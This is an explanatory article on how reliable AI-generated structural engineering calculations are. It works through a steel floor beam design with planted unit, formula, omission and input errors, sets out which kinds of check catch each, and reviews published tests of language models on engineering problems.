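# Reliability of AI-Generated Engineering Calculations and the Need for Independent Checking

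## Engineering calculations, how they are checked, and how AI produces them

An engineering calculation is the written working an engineer uses to show that a beam, a foundation, a machine part or a whole building will bear the loads on it. Engineers make mistakes in this work, so a second engineer normally checks it before anyone builds. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, engineers have also been able to get calculations from language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems that produce text, including calculations and computer code, in reply to a written request. Models now write calculations step by step, with formulas, numbers and references to standards. Many of these calculations are right, but some look complete and are wrong, and an error that nobody catches can lead to a structure that injures people.

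### What a calculation contains

The calculation package for a single beam starts with the requirements, which are what the beam must support, over what distance and in what kind of building. It then lists the loads (the beam's own weight, people, furniture, perhaps snow) and the assumptions, such as how firmly the supports hold the beam's ends and what grade of steel the builder will use. The analysis gives the forces and deflections that the loads cause in the beam, which are called the demand. The design passes if the demand does not exceed the capacity, which is what the beam can bear. The steps include references to a design code, a published standard such as a Eurocode that sets the loads and formulas to use and the limits a design must meet. A reader should be able to trace every number back to a clause, a formula and a defined quantity. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation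 models* sets the same expectation for calculations that engineers prepare with a model's help.

For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the central step is one line. The bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam, is greatest at mid-span and equals

M = wL²/8

where w is the load per metre and L the span. With 10 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres, M is 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres.

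No such formula exists for a whole building, so engineers use a solver, conventional software that computes a structure's response and gives the same output for the same input. Most are finite-element programs, which divide the structure into many small elements and solve the equations for all of them together. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) lists the inputs an engineer must enter first, which are the coordinates of every node, which elements connect which nodes, the supports, the materials and the loads. This work grows quickly with the size of the structure, and the solver processes wrong entries the same way as correct ones.

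The finished structure also usually doesn't reveal a calculation error, which can go unnoticed for decades while the building stands. Thoft-Christensen (2007) points out in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and that because most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength stay unknown too.

### What safety factors cover

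Design codes build in a margin. Calgaro (2021), in *Eurocodes reliability basics*, describes the usual device, the partial factor: the code multiplies the loads by one set of numbers and divides the resistances by another. In outline, the designer must show that

γ_F × E ≤ R / γ_M

where E is the demand from the specified loads, R the capacity at the specified material strength, and the two gammas are factors that are generally larger than one.

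Thoft-Christensen sorts the uncertainties behind these factors into three kinds. Physical uncertainty is the natural variation in loads, dimensions and materials. Statistical uncertainty comes from testing a limited number of samples. Model uncertainty is the difference between theory and the real structure, which Thoft-Christensen expresses as the ratio of actual to predicted strength. Without these uncertainties, a factor barely above one would be enough.

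The margins are not set for the worst imaginable case either. Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a column supporting six floors, where the load on each floor changes at random every hour and is at its maximum 1% of the time. The chance that all six loads reach their maximum at the same time at least once in 50 years is about one in a million, so designing for it would waste money. Code writers use this kind of reasoning to choose factors for quantities that vary around a known value.

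Safety factors may not cover a blunder, because blunders do not scatter around a known value. With a load factor of 1.5 and, for simplicity, no factor on strength, the beam in the earlier example must be able to bear 67.5 kilonewton-metres, so it can carry 1.5 times the expected load. If the designer misreads the drawing and takes the span as 3 metres instead of 6, the formula gives 11.25 kilonewton-metres, and the factor raises this wrong figure to about 16.9. The designer then chooses a beam to suit, but the ordinary load produces 45 kilonewton-metres in it, about 2.7 times what it can bear.

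Structural safety researchers have long made this point. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and concluded that partial factors cover variation in geometry, materials, loads and modelling but not human error. They grant that a generous margin absorbs some mistakes, but it does not affect how often people make them or how large they are. They also quote an earlier researcher, Allen, who judged safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". *Risk, Liability and QA in Construction Engineering* (1993) goes further, arguing that too much attention to partial factors disguises the real risk of failure.

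Many of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed attribute between 60% and 90% of structural failures to human error. Ren and colleagues object that investigators tend to stop once they have found a person to blame, without asking what led to the mistake or let it through, such as a budget with too little in it for checking. This objection concerns how investigators explain the errors. It does not challenge the finding that most failures come from human error rather than from material that happened to be weak.

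The Eurocodes assume that designs are checked. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* lists the assumptions of the head Eurocode, including that appropriately qualified and experienced people do the design, under adequate control and supervision. The safety margins in the design rules hold only if these conditions are met.

### Three checks

Checking can mean several quite different activities, and much confusion about AI calculations comes from running them together.

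A **unit check** confirms that the units on both sides of every equation agree and that conversions are right. In the beam formula, kilonewtons per metre times metres squared gives kilonewton-metres, the correct unit for a bending moment. If someone enters a load in newtons where the formula expects kilonewtons, the answer is out by a factor of a thousand.

A **code-compliance review** confirms that the designer made every check the design code requires, using the right clause and limit. A beam that is strong enough in bending may still sag too much, but if the calculation omits deflection, every number in it can still be correct. Such reviews have become harder because, as Thoft-Christensen notes, the newer codes are more complex than the old ones and more likely to be misinterpreted.

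**Independent recomputation** means working out the result again from the original requirements, by another person or method, without following the first calculation.

Repeating the sums on the page with a calculator is a weaker check than independent recomputation, though the two are easily confused. For the misread beam, a checker who repeats the sums confirms that 10 × 9 / 8 is 11.25 and signs the calculation. A checker who starts from the drawing instead reads a span of 6 metres, gets 45, and sees that the two answers conflict. Repeating the sums tests whether the conclusion follows from what is on the page, but only starting afresh also tests whether the right things are on the page. Starting afresh takes far more work because the checker has to redo a good part of the design, which is presumably why organisations limit its use.

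### Who may check: the UK highways scheme

The rules for bridges and other structures on Britain's main roads show how one authority rations checking. They appear in National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), part of the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges. They originated in the early 1970s, after bridges failed during erection at Yarra in Australia, at Milford Haven in Wales, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. After the Merrison Report on these failures, the British transport ministry decided to keep examining design criteria and methods but not computations, for which it would require a certificate of independent check.

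That division still applies. The technical approval authority, the body that approves a scheme, agrees the design principles in advance. Designers do not submit their calculations to it, and it does not review any they send. The designer and the checker remain responsible for the "arithmetical correctness of the calculations", so if the checker misses a wrong number, no official will look for it later.

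How far the checker must stand from the designer depends on the category of the structure:

| Category | Typical structures | Who may check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls holding back more than 1.5 m but less than 2.5 m | Another engineer, who may come from the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m with little skew; retaining walls from 2.5 m to under 7 m | Another engineer, who may come from the design team |
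| 2 | Whatever falls outside categories 0, 1 and 3 | A check team independent of the design team, which may come from the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex structures, including any span over 50 m, movable bridges, suspension systems, post-tensioned concrete and retaining walls of 14 m or more | A check team from a separate organisation, which the designer proposes and the authority agrees |

The authority can move a structure to a higher or lower category according to the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and its whole-life cost. A design in category 0 or 1 that departs from the published standards will typically move to category 2.

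National Highways also requires an independent checker to keep their analytical models and work separate from the designer's, and the two sides may not exchange calculation sheets. They need not use the same method of analysis. They may consult each other to make sure their results are comparable, but this slightly weakens the separation because the two teams can influence each other toward the same answer. The checker must also confirm that the calculated results are transferred correctly to the drawings, and is responsible for the accuracy of any software used in the check.

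These are the rules as they stood in February 2025, and National Highways has since replaced that version. Standards for Highways, which publishes the manual, lists CG 300 among 52 documents amended to fit a new edition of the manual for construction works. Its *General Principles & Scheme Governance* dates the republication to September 2025. The one works document listed against CG 300 concerns minor structures, so there is little reason to expect changes to the rules on who checks what.

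### Three ways a model produces a number

An AI model can now arrive at a number by three routes. People often dismiss AI calculations by saying that models predict text and do not compute, which is about half right for current systems. Guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers includes a version of this claim about large language models (LLMs): "LLMs don't 'calculate'; they predict text." ChatGPT, running on the older model GPT-4, wrote that sentence when the Institution asked how reliable such systems are at calculations. The Institution checked the answer and published it in June 2025.

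One way an AI model can produce a calculation is to write the number directly in its text. The model builds its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, and it generates a figure such as a bending moment in the same way as the words around it. The figure may well be correct, but the reader has no way to trace it. *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?* (Bekele, 2026) explains that a model working this way reconstructs formulas from patterns in its training instead of reading them from a citable source, and that nothing guarantees it will use the same variant of the formula tomorrow. Bekele, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, does not doubt that the models are capable, but objects that nobody can audit the result.

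An AI model can also write a computer program and run it to do the calculation. Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan of San Diego State University describe a test of this in STRUCTURE magazine, using ChatGPT with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest public model. They gave it pictures of five structures whose internal forces cannot be found from equilibrium alone, and let it try each one three times. ChatGPT read the lengths, loads and supports correctly from the drawings, picked a classical method, then wrote and ran a Python program. For one problem it used a different method in each attempt. Some answers were right, but many were wrong, a few of them by a lot, and ChatGPT could fail on a problem it had solved in another attempt. Python does arithmetic reliably, so the errors were most likely in the programs ChatGPT wrote.

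On this route the model may even write the finite-element code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models write such code and how well they write tests that tell correct code from incorrect code. The models ranked differently on the two tasks, so a model that is good at producing an analysis is not necessarily as good at catching a faulty one.

The remaining route is to call an existing, tested solver. The model supplies the input and the solver does the mathematics. A model that can run programs and take several steps on its own to finish a task is called an agent, and most engineering systems of this kind consist of one or more agents. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical system, in which some agents work out from the user's description what the structural model must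 contain, and others translate that into scripts for the widely used analysis programs ETABS, SAP2000 or OpenSees. Bekele's own system, GeoMCP, takes the same approach to foundations on a smaller scale. Each method is stored in a readable file with its equations, units and sources, and a fixed program evaluates the file and checks that the units are consistent. GeoMCP's results closely matched the published values for a strip foundation from the European Commission's worked examples.

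*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) surveys examples of agents paired with ordinary code, from reinforced-concrete design to blast safety, and calls the combination "a widely adopted, common practice".

When an AI system runs code or calls a solver, its arithmetic is as exact as in any engineering office. But the model still predicts text to decide which loads apply, how the supports behave, which clause governs and where the nodes go. The solver then calculates the consequences of those decisions, whether they are right or wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* reports that an earlier agent handled single beams reliably, but that when researchers moved on to flat frames, difficulties arose with spatial reasoning and with staying reliable over many steps. These are failures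 in describing the structure, so more accurate arithmetic would not fix them.

A derivation with every step laid out and a clause number beside each formula looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and often the same whether a solver produced the figures or the model wrote them itself. When a person has done the work, tidy and complete working is fair evidence of care, because setting it out takes time and people notice slips while they do it. Reviewers often rely on that sign, and reasonably so. But a model produces tidy working in seconds, whatever the quality of its reasoning. A reviewer given a neatly typed calculation for the beam with the misread span would find the correct formula, correct arithmetic and consistent units, even though the beam is far too weak.

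## A worked beam design: which check catches which error

An ordinary floor beam shows how the checks differ. The beam is a British rolled I-section, the 406x140x46 (roughly 406 mm deep, 140 mm wide and 46 kg per metre), in S355 steel, which at this thickness yields at 355 newtons per square millimetre. It spans 8 metres between simple supports and carries a strip of light timber office floor 4 metres wide. The permanent load, including the beam's own weight, is 3.7 kN/m. The imposed load of people and furniture is 2.5 kN per square metre of floor, or 10 kN/m along the beam. Assume for now that the floor also keeps the top of the beam from moving sideways.

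### The correct calculation

The Eurocodes multiply permanent load by 1.35 and imposed load by 1.5, so the design load is

w = 1.35 × 3.7 + 1.5 × 10 = 20 kN/m

and the bending moment at mid-span is

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm

The bending capacity is the yield strength times the plastic modulus, a property of the cross-section's shape and size. The steel supplier STAD's *Technical data* lists the modulus as 887.6 cm³, or 887,600 mm³. Multiplying this by the yield strength of 355 N/mm² gives 315 million newton-millimetres, or 315 kNm, so the beam uses 51% of its bending capacity. The plastic modulus applies only if the flanges and web are thick enough not to buckle locally first, and in this section they are. Shear is not a concern because each support takes 80 kN and the web can resist more than 500 kN.

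Deflection comes from the imposed load alone, without the safety factor:

δ = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

Here w is 10 N/mm, L is 8,000 mm, E is the stiffness of steel, 210,000 N/mm², and I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape resists bending. STAD lists I as 15,685 cm⁴, or 156.85 million mm⁴. These values give a deflection of 16.2 mm. A common limit for deflection under imposed load is the span divided by 360, which *Quick Methods* (Hanson, 2006) uses as an example. For this beam the limit is 22.2 mm, so it passes.

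A second table, British Steel's *UK sections datasheets* (2026), lists the same beam with I at 15,856 cm⁴ and the plastic modulus at 897 cm³, both about 1% higher than in the first. The outer dimensions agree to the tenth of a millimetre, but the radius of the curved corner between web and flange is 12.7 mm in British Steel's table and 10.2 mm in the other. According to SCI's *Section properties*, which explains how Britain's standard steel tables are calculated, the second moment of area includes these corners. The larger radius adds about 49 mm² of metal nearly 190 mm from the beam's centre, which raises I by 171 cm⁴, exactly the difference between the tables. With British Steel's figures, the capacity becomes 318 kNm and the deflection 16.0 mm. Two correct calculations can therefore differ by 1%, and a checker who requires identical digits will flag correct work as wrong.

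### Five kinds of error

Hanson, a civil engineer who interviewed 35 structural engineers about how they find mistakes, sorts the errors in a design into idealisations of the structure, assumptions built into the formulas, rounding, and human error. Human error, which safety factors do not cover, is too broad a category to say which check will help, so it is worth splitting further:

- An **arithmetic** error is a wrong sum, such as adding 5 and 15 and getting 18.
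- A **unit** error is a quantity in the wrong unit or a wrong conversion.
- A **formula** error is a correct evaluation of an equation that does not fit the case.
- An **omission** is a required check that the calculation leaves out.
- An **input** error is a wrong fact about the building, the loads or the material.

Repeating the sums catches the first kind of error. If the designer had got 18 kN/m, the moment would have come out as 144 kNm, which looks plausible and has the right units, but anyone with a calculator would have found the slip. The other four kinds are harder to catch, and the five errors planted below, one at a time, are all of those kinds. The analysis is the same whether a person or a model made the mistake.

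The examples were chosen to show how the checks differ, so they cannot show how often models make each error. Those rates have to be measured, and they depend on the model and the task. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) reports that even on beams with a single load, Llama-3.3 70B, an older open model, averaged 87.1% correct for point loads and 93.6% for short distributed loads.

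### Two unit errors, one quiet and one loud

In the first planted error, the designer writes the design load as 20 kN instead of 20 kN/m. The next step might then treat 20 kN as the total load W spread along the beam, using either the textbook formula WL/8 or a program that takes total load as an input. Either gives a moment of 20 × 8 / 8 = 20 kNm, an eighth of the true value, and the beam appears to use 6% of its capacity.

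A unit check catches this error if it includes the line before WL/8, where two quantities in kN/m are added and the total is given in kN. A checker who tests only the final formula will miss the error, because kilonewtons times metres correctly gives kilonewton-metres. Repeating the arithmetic also misses it, because 5 plus 15 is 20 and 20 × 8 / 8 is 20.

A rougher test is to ask whether the answer is about the right size. A beam at 6% of its capacity ought to make an engineer wonder why anyone chose it. Hanson gives a rule of thumb for this check, which is that a steel beam's depth should be roughly a twenty-fourth of its span. For an 8-metre span that is 333 mm, so a beam 403 mm deep is in the normal range, and a calculation that shows it using almost none of its capacity is suspicious. This order-of-magnitude check depends on someone having a feel for the answer and using it.

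The second unit error is in the deflection calculation, where the designer enters the table's 15,685 cm⁴ as 15,685 mm⁴. One cm⁴ is 10,000 mm⁴, so the calculated stiffness is 10,000 times too low and the deflection comes out at 162 metres, which anyone would reject without a formal check.

A unit check also catches the error, but only if the calculation carries units through every line. If the working shows only bare numbers, such as "I = 15,685", there are no units to compare and the arithmetic is correct. This is a good reason to use calculation software that attaches a unit to each quantity, as Bekele's GeoMCP does. Even then, a person or a model has to enter the right unit, because the software will accept "15,685 mm⁴" as a valid second moment of area.

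The conversion error that produced 162 metres was harmless because it made the beam look worse, but an error in the other direction can produce a pass. The plastic modulus is in cm³, which converts to mm³ with a factor of 1,000. A designer who has just converted I with a factor of 10,000 and uses the same factor again gets a capacity of 3,151 kNm, and the beam passes at 5%. British Steel's table also gives the warping constant, which the buckling calculation below needs, in dm⁶, where the factor is 10¹².

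### The right units and the wrong formula

In the third planted error, the designer uses the deflection formula for a beam whose ends are clamped so that they cannot rotate:

δ = wL⁴ / 384EI

The only difference is the missing 5, which reduces the result from 16.2 mm to 3.2 mm. Since 5 has no units, both formulas give millimetres, so a unit check would not reveal the error. Repeating the arithmetic gives 3.2 mm again. A code-compliance reviewer would find a deflection check that uses the right limit and passes comfortably. An order-of-magnitude check might make someone suspicious, but few people investigate a result as favourable as a small deflection.

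Recomputation does catch the error. A checker who starts from the drawing sees a beam on simple supports, uses the formula for that case and gets 16. An attentive reader could also find the error by noticing that the original uses inconsistent formulas, since the moment formula wL²/8 assumes ends that rotate freely and the deflection formula assumes clamped ends. If the ends were clamped, each support would have to resist a moment of about 107 kNm, and the connections would have to be designed for it.

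This beam happens to pass with either deflection, since both 3.2 mm and 16.2 mm are under the 22.2 mm limit. If the imposed load were raised to 15 kN/m, the moment would be 220 kNm, still well within the capacity, but the true deflection would be 24 mm and the beam would fail. The wrong formula would give 4.9 mm, which would pass.

Human engineers have long misjudged how parts are held. Building Engineer's *Critical issue with staircases in public building discovered* describes a fabricator's calculation that modelled steel plates as bending in a way they could not, which made the verification "basically meaningless". The design team's structural engineer and the certifying engineer both checked the proposal and missed the error. Published guidance can also be wrong. CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026), from a British scheme to which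 engineers report safety concerns, passes on a concern about a worked example in a design guide. If a worked example is wrong, a designer and a checker who both learned the method from it will agree with each other, so a checker who uses a different method is more likely to find the error.

### The check that is not there

The fourth error is the most dangerous of the five, because every line of the calculation is correct. The mistake is the assumption that the floor grips the beam. The joists may merely rest on it, or the builder may not have laid the floor yet. The upper part of a loaded beam is in compression and can bow sideways, as a slender column does. The lower part is in tension and stays straighter, so the beam twists as it bows. Engineers call this lateral-torsional buckling, and it can bring a beam down long before the steel yields.

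The load at which it happens depends on the length between points that hold the beam sideways. Access Steel's *Elastic critical moment for lateral torsional buckling* (2008) gives the moment at which an ideally straight beam buckles as

M_cr = C₁ × (π²EI_z / L²) × √( I_w/I_z + L²GI_t / (π²EI_z) )

where I_z is the second moment of area for sideways bending, I_t and I_w measure the section's resistance to twisting and to the warping that goes with it, and G is steel's stiffness in shear, 80,770 N/mm². The factor C₁ allows for the shape of the bending moment along the beam and is 1.127 for an even load. British Steel's values are 538 cm⁴ for I_z, 20.2 cm⁴ for I_t and 0.207 dm⁶ for I_w. The calculation then runs:

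- π²EI_z/L² = 174 kN
- I_w/I_z = 38,500 mm²
- L²GI_t/(π²EI_z) = 93,600 mm²
- the square root of the last two added together = 363 mm, or 0.363 m
- M_cr = 1.127 × 174 × 0.363 = about 71 kNm

*Stability of Steel Beams and Columns* (Gardner, 2011) explains how Eurocode 3, the European code for steel structures, turns the critical moment into a design resistance. For rolled beams, the code multiplies the 315 kNm by a reduction factor that may not exceed the ratio of the critical moment to 315 kNm, so the resistance can never be more than the critical moment. The calculation shows the beam at 51% of its capacity, but the demand of 160 kNm is more than twice what the beam can bear.

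Even without the safety factors, the full load of 13.7 kN/m produces a moment of 110 kNm, far over the critical moment of 71 kNm. The permanent load alone produces about 30 kNm, so the beam would stand while the office was empty. An ideally straight beam would buckle when the imposed load reached 5.2 kN/m, about half of what the designer allowed for, and a real one could buckle at a lower load. If the load sat on the top flange and could move sideways with it, as Gardner says of a free-standing brick wall, the critical moment would drop to about 56 kNm.

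Repeating the sums will never show any of this. The units are right, 160 kNm is a sensible moment, and the beam's depth satisfies Hanson's rule of thumb. Running the beam through a solver may not help either, because an ordinary linear analysis returns 160 kNm and 16 mm, and checks for buckling only if the user asks for it.

A code-compliance review catches this error because a reviewer working through Eurocode 3 reaches the clause on the buckling resistance of beams and finds no matching line in the calculation. Gardner also gives a quick test that suits such a review. For S355 steel, dividing the unrestrained length by the section's sideways radius of gyration, here 30.2 mm, and then by 85 gives a cautious estimate of slenderness. British practice lets designers ignore this kind of buckling in rolled beams only up to a slenderness of 0.4. The test gives 3.1 for this beam and the more exact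 method gives 2.1, both well above that limit.

The reviewer has to use the right edition of the code and the right national annex. New Steel Construction's *Technical Digest 2025* (2026) includes an article on the changes in an updated Eurocode 3. The 0.4 comes from the UK's national annex, so it may not hold elsewhere. A model trained on several editions and several countries' annexes could easily cite a real clause from the wrong one.

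A review that only ticks off clauses can also miss a check that is present but wrong, such as a buckling check that reads "beam fully restrained by floor" when the floor does not fully restrain the beam. In Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs*, an engineer who checks applications for a local authority reports finding at least one incorrect design a week, mostly for house extensions and loft conversions. Some designs showed beams under timber floors as fully restrained, but those beams failed when the engineer assessed them over the full span. The engineer blames people who fill in the boxes of a design program without understanding them. The problem appeared in designs to older British standards but not in those to Eurocode 3, which has more guidance and fewer unqualified users. A language model could bring more unqualified users to Eurocode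 3, because it can produce a calculation for someone who has never opened the code.

Professional firms make the mistake too. CROSS's *Overestimation of lateral torsional buckling restraints* (2025) concerns the load capacity of a temporary structure that another firm had designed.

Independent recomputation catches the omission if the second engineer designs the beam to the code from scratch. It fails if the second engineer works only through the first calculation's headings (moment, shear, deflection), because the two engineers can then agree that the beam is adequate without either having checked buckling. A checker can also compare the buckling resistance with published tables such as SteelConstruction.info's *SCI P363 Steel building design*, which list the resistances of standard members in S355.

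### The wrong building

For the fifth error, the floor again restrains the beam and the original calculation is unchanged, but the client intends to use the room for large gatherings rather than as an office.

Design codes set imposed loads by use. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* reproduces the Eurocode ranges: 2.0 to 3.0 kN/m² for offices, 3.0 to 5.0 for areas open to crowds, and 5.0 to 7.5 for areas open to large crowds. The 2025 edition of the loading code, as summarised in Genorma's *EN 1991-1-1:2025* (2025), still assigns loads by category of use. With the 4-metre strip of floor, the results for this beam are:

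| Use | Imposed load on the beam | Bending moment | Share of capacity | Deflection (limit 22 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 2.5 kN/m² | 10 kN/m | 160 kNm | 51% | 16 mm |
| Large crowds, 5.0 kN/m² | 20 kN/m | 280 kNm | 89% | 32 mm |
| Large crowds, 7.5 kN/m² | 30 kN/m | 400 kNm | 127% | 49 mm |

The beam is strong enough at the bottom of the range for large crowds but sags too much, and at the top it is not strong enough.

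No check that starts from the calculation's own inputs can find this error. The units agree, and 2.5 kN/m² is a correct value for an office, taken from the correct clause. A second engineer, a solver or another model that receives "imposed load 10 kN/m" will produce 160 kNm again, and the agreement will look like confirmation. To find the error, someone has to check what the room is for in the client's requirements, or ask the client if those are out of date. The misread span in the earlier example was the same kind of error, but it could be checked against a drawing.

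Material and section data are inputs too, and people tend to trust them more than they should. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes an engineer finding wrong data for a steel section in a program's database. Running the program again would repeat the error. Printed tables need checking as well. British Steel lists another beam, the 406x260x132, with a web 16.3 mm thick and a cross-section of 180 cm². Steel weighs 7,850 kg per cubic metre, so a beam of that section would weigh 141 kg per metre, but the same row gives 132.5. The next heavier beam in the series has a web of only 14.9 mm, and a web of 13.3 mm would fit the stated weight, so 16.3 is probably a misprint. The other properties in the row follow from the thicker web, so if it is a misprint, they overstate the beam's stiffness by about 2.5%. An error of that size would rarely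 matter, but multiplying area by density takes seconds and can catch wrong section data that checking the later formulas would miss.

### Errors against checks

The table shows which checks catch each of the five planted errors and the simple arithmetic slip. It has separate columns for recomputing from the inputs listed in the calculation and for independent recomputation.

| Error | Repeating the sums | Unit check | Order-of-magnitude check | Code-compliance review | Recomputing from the listed inputs | Independent recomputation |
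|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: 5 + 15 = 18 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unit: load in kN, not kN/m | No | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, if the list gives the original loads | Yes |
| Unit: cm⁴ read as mm⁴ | No | Only if the working carries units | Yes | Shows a failure but not its cause | Yes | Yes |
| Formula: clamped-end deflection | No | No | Unlikely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omission: no buckling check | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the checker adds it | Yes, if done to the full code |
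| Input: wrong building use | No | No | No | No, if it accepts the stated use | No | Yes, if the requirements are right |

Independent recomputation catches the most errors, but the other checks are still worth doing. Recomputation takes more work, and its last two entries in the table are conditional. A second engineer can forget buckling for the same reasons as the first, and a list of required clauses guards against this better than another person's memory. The quicker checks also show where an error is. Two engineers who get 20 and 160 kNm know that one of them is wrong, while the unit check identifies the line that contains the mistake.

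Hanson's interviews with engineers support this to some extent. In the 87 cases they described, comparing two approaches or results was the most common way of finding a problem (23 cases), just ahead of previous experience (22). Another 14 problems were found only during or after construction. After a fuller analysis of the interviews, *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2021) recommended that training emphasize comparison and that designers share responsibility for quality with reviewers.

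The checks therefore complement each other, and a design office using a model can divide them between software and people. Ordinary software should repeat the sums and track the units on every calculation, since this takes almost no effort. Someone then has to check the calculation against the design code and the building itself to find the missing buckling check and the wrong building use, the two errors here that could bring the floor down.

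## Tests on problems with known answers

Researchers measure how often models make errors like those in the floor beam by giving them problems with known answers and counting the correct responses. Published scores range from under 10% to nearly 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in which model the researchers tested, whether it could run code, what kind of problem they set and who marked the answers.

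### A statics exam and eight beams

Early tests used problems from statics, the study of forces on objects that stay still, which most engineering students learn first. In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a typical first-year statics exam. A version they customised with standing instructions scored 82%, compared with 75% for the students. It stopped making arithmetic errors once it did the calculations in Python, but it still got the support forces of an overhanging beam wrong, and the same prompt could produce different answers.

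*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* looked at that variation more closely by asking Llama-3.3 70B for the support forces of eight beams, each 10 metres long. Four beams had a support at each end. The other four had one at an end and one at mid-span, so half the beam overhung. The researchers moved the load along each beam a metre at a time and ran every version 500 times. On the beams with two end supports, Llama's accuracy was about 90% with a single load and about 75% with two. On the overhanging beam with a 10 kN load on the free half and an even load along the whole length, its accuracy fell below 10%.

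The overhanging case is hard because one support may have to pull the beam down. If the 10 kN load is at the free tip and the even load is 10 kN per metre, the even load totals 100 kN and is centred over the mid-span support, which carries all of it. The tip load would rotate the beam about that support, so the end support has to hold the beam down with 10 kN, and the mid-span support carries 120 kN. Assuming that supports always push upwards therefore gives the wrong answer. In one of the wrong answers that the researchers examined, Llama calculated the size of a force correctly but gave its direction as down instead of up. In another, it split a load equally between two supports although the load stood directly on one of them.

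The same Llama model scored over 99% on the same beams when the researchers had it write input for a solver instead of working out the forces in text. Their prompt included a complete example of such input, so the result covers a narrow family of problems.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models perform. The mistake with overhanging beams is still instructive because it concerned how the structure behaves.

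### Arithmetic is a small share of the errors

Later tests moved from analysis to design. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine branches of engineering, 13 of them structural. Such tasks have many acceptable answers, so the researchers wrote a program for each one that tested the model's design against the stated requirements, often by simulation. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, passing on 34% of its attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the structural tasks, with 50%. No model passed 30% on the mechanical tasks, and none passed any of the analogue chip tasks.

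The researchers then went through the failed designs of three models by hand and labelled the errors, sometimes with more than one label per design. For two of the models the labels divide like this:

| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked the engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Broke a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Applied a memorised solution that did not fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
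| Invented an equation, parameter or design | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Computed wrongly | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

For the third model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrong computation made up 9.0% of errors, so a checker who only repeated the arithmetic would catch fewer than one in ten. The memorised solutions resemble the clamped-end deflection formula used for the floor beam, which is a correct textbook equation for a different kind of beam.

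Guo and colleagues also sent each failed design back to the model with the test results. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset. This was a large gain, but the feedback came from the same program that graded the designs. Few engineers have a program that can check every requirement of a job, although some research systems come close. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), compliance rose from 56.8% to 98.6% when a solver and a code checker evaluated each attempt.

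At first sight a test from January 2026 contradicts the finding about arithmetic. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, gave six models 100 problems that lead to equations with the unknown inside a logarithm, an exponential or the like. Nobody can simply rearrange such an equation. The usual way is the Newton-Raphson method, which starts from a guess x and improves it step by step:

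x_new = x − f(x) / f′(x)

where f(x) = 0 is the equation and f′ its slope. In one version of the test the models had to return the number directly. In the other they supplied only the equation and a first guess, and a program did the iterating. The direct answers were off by 100% on average and the solver-assisted ones by 26%.

The models did badly at arithmetic here because the prompt told them to give the numerical answer directly, without a program to do the iteration. EngDesign gave its models a field for step-by-step reasoning. The contrast is real and supports letting a program iterate, but the sizes of the errors are less trustworthy, as a quick check with a calculator shows.

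The largest errors were in electronics, where direct answers were off by 510% on average. A typical problem is to find the voltage across a diode in series with a 1,000-ohm resistor and a 5-volt supply, and the answer is 0.70 volts. Kodathala and Vunnam blame the exponential in the diode's equation, which turns a small change in voltage into a huge change in current. But the exponential also makes the voltage easy to guess, because it barely changes with the supply. Doubling the supply to 10 volts raises the answer only to 0.72. Over the whole range of values in the test, the voltage stays between about 0.46 and 0.84, so a model that always answered 0.7 would never be off by much more than 50%. An average error of 510% must have another cause, perhaps answers to a different question or faults in the answer key.

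Rounding in the answer key can also make correct answers look wrong. The key gives every answer to three decimal places, but some of the gas problems have answers of around 0.001. A model that correctly answers 0.0014 where the key gives 0.001 gets an error of 40%.

In the solver-assisted route, the program stopped iterating when it came close to the answer in the key, which no engineer would have. In practice, it would have to stop when successive guesses agreed. Even with this help, the average error was 26%. Newton-Raphson is very accurate when the equation is right and the first guess is sensible, so much of this error presumably came from models writing down the wrong equation. The same kind of mistake dominates in EngDesign.

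### Simulations that run and are wrong

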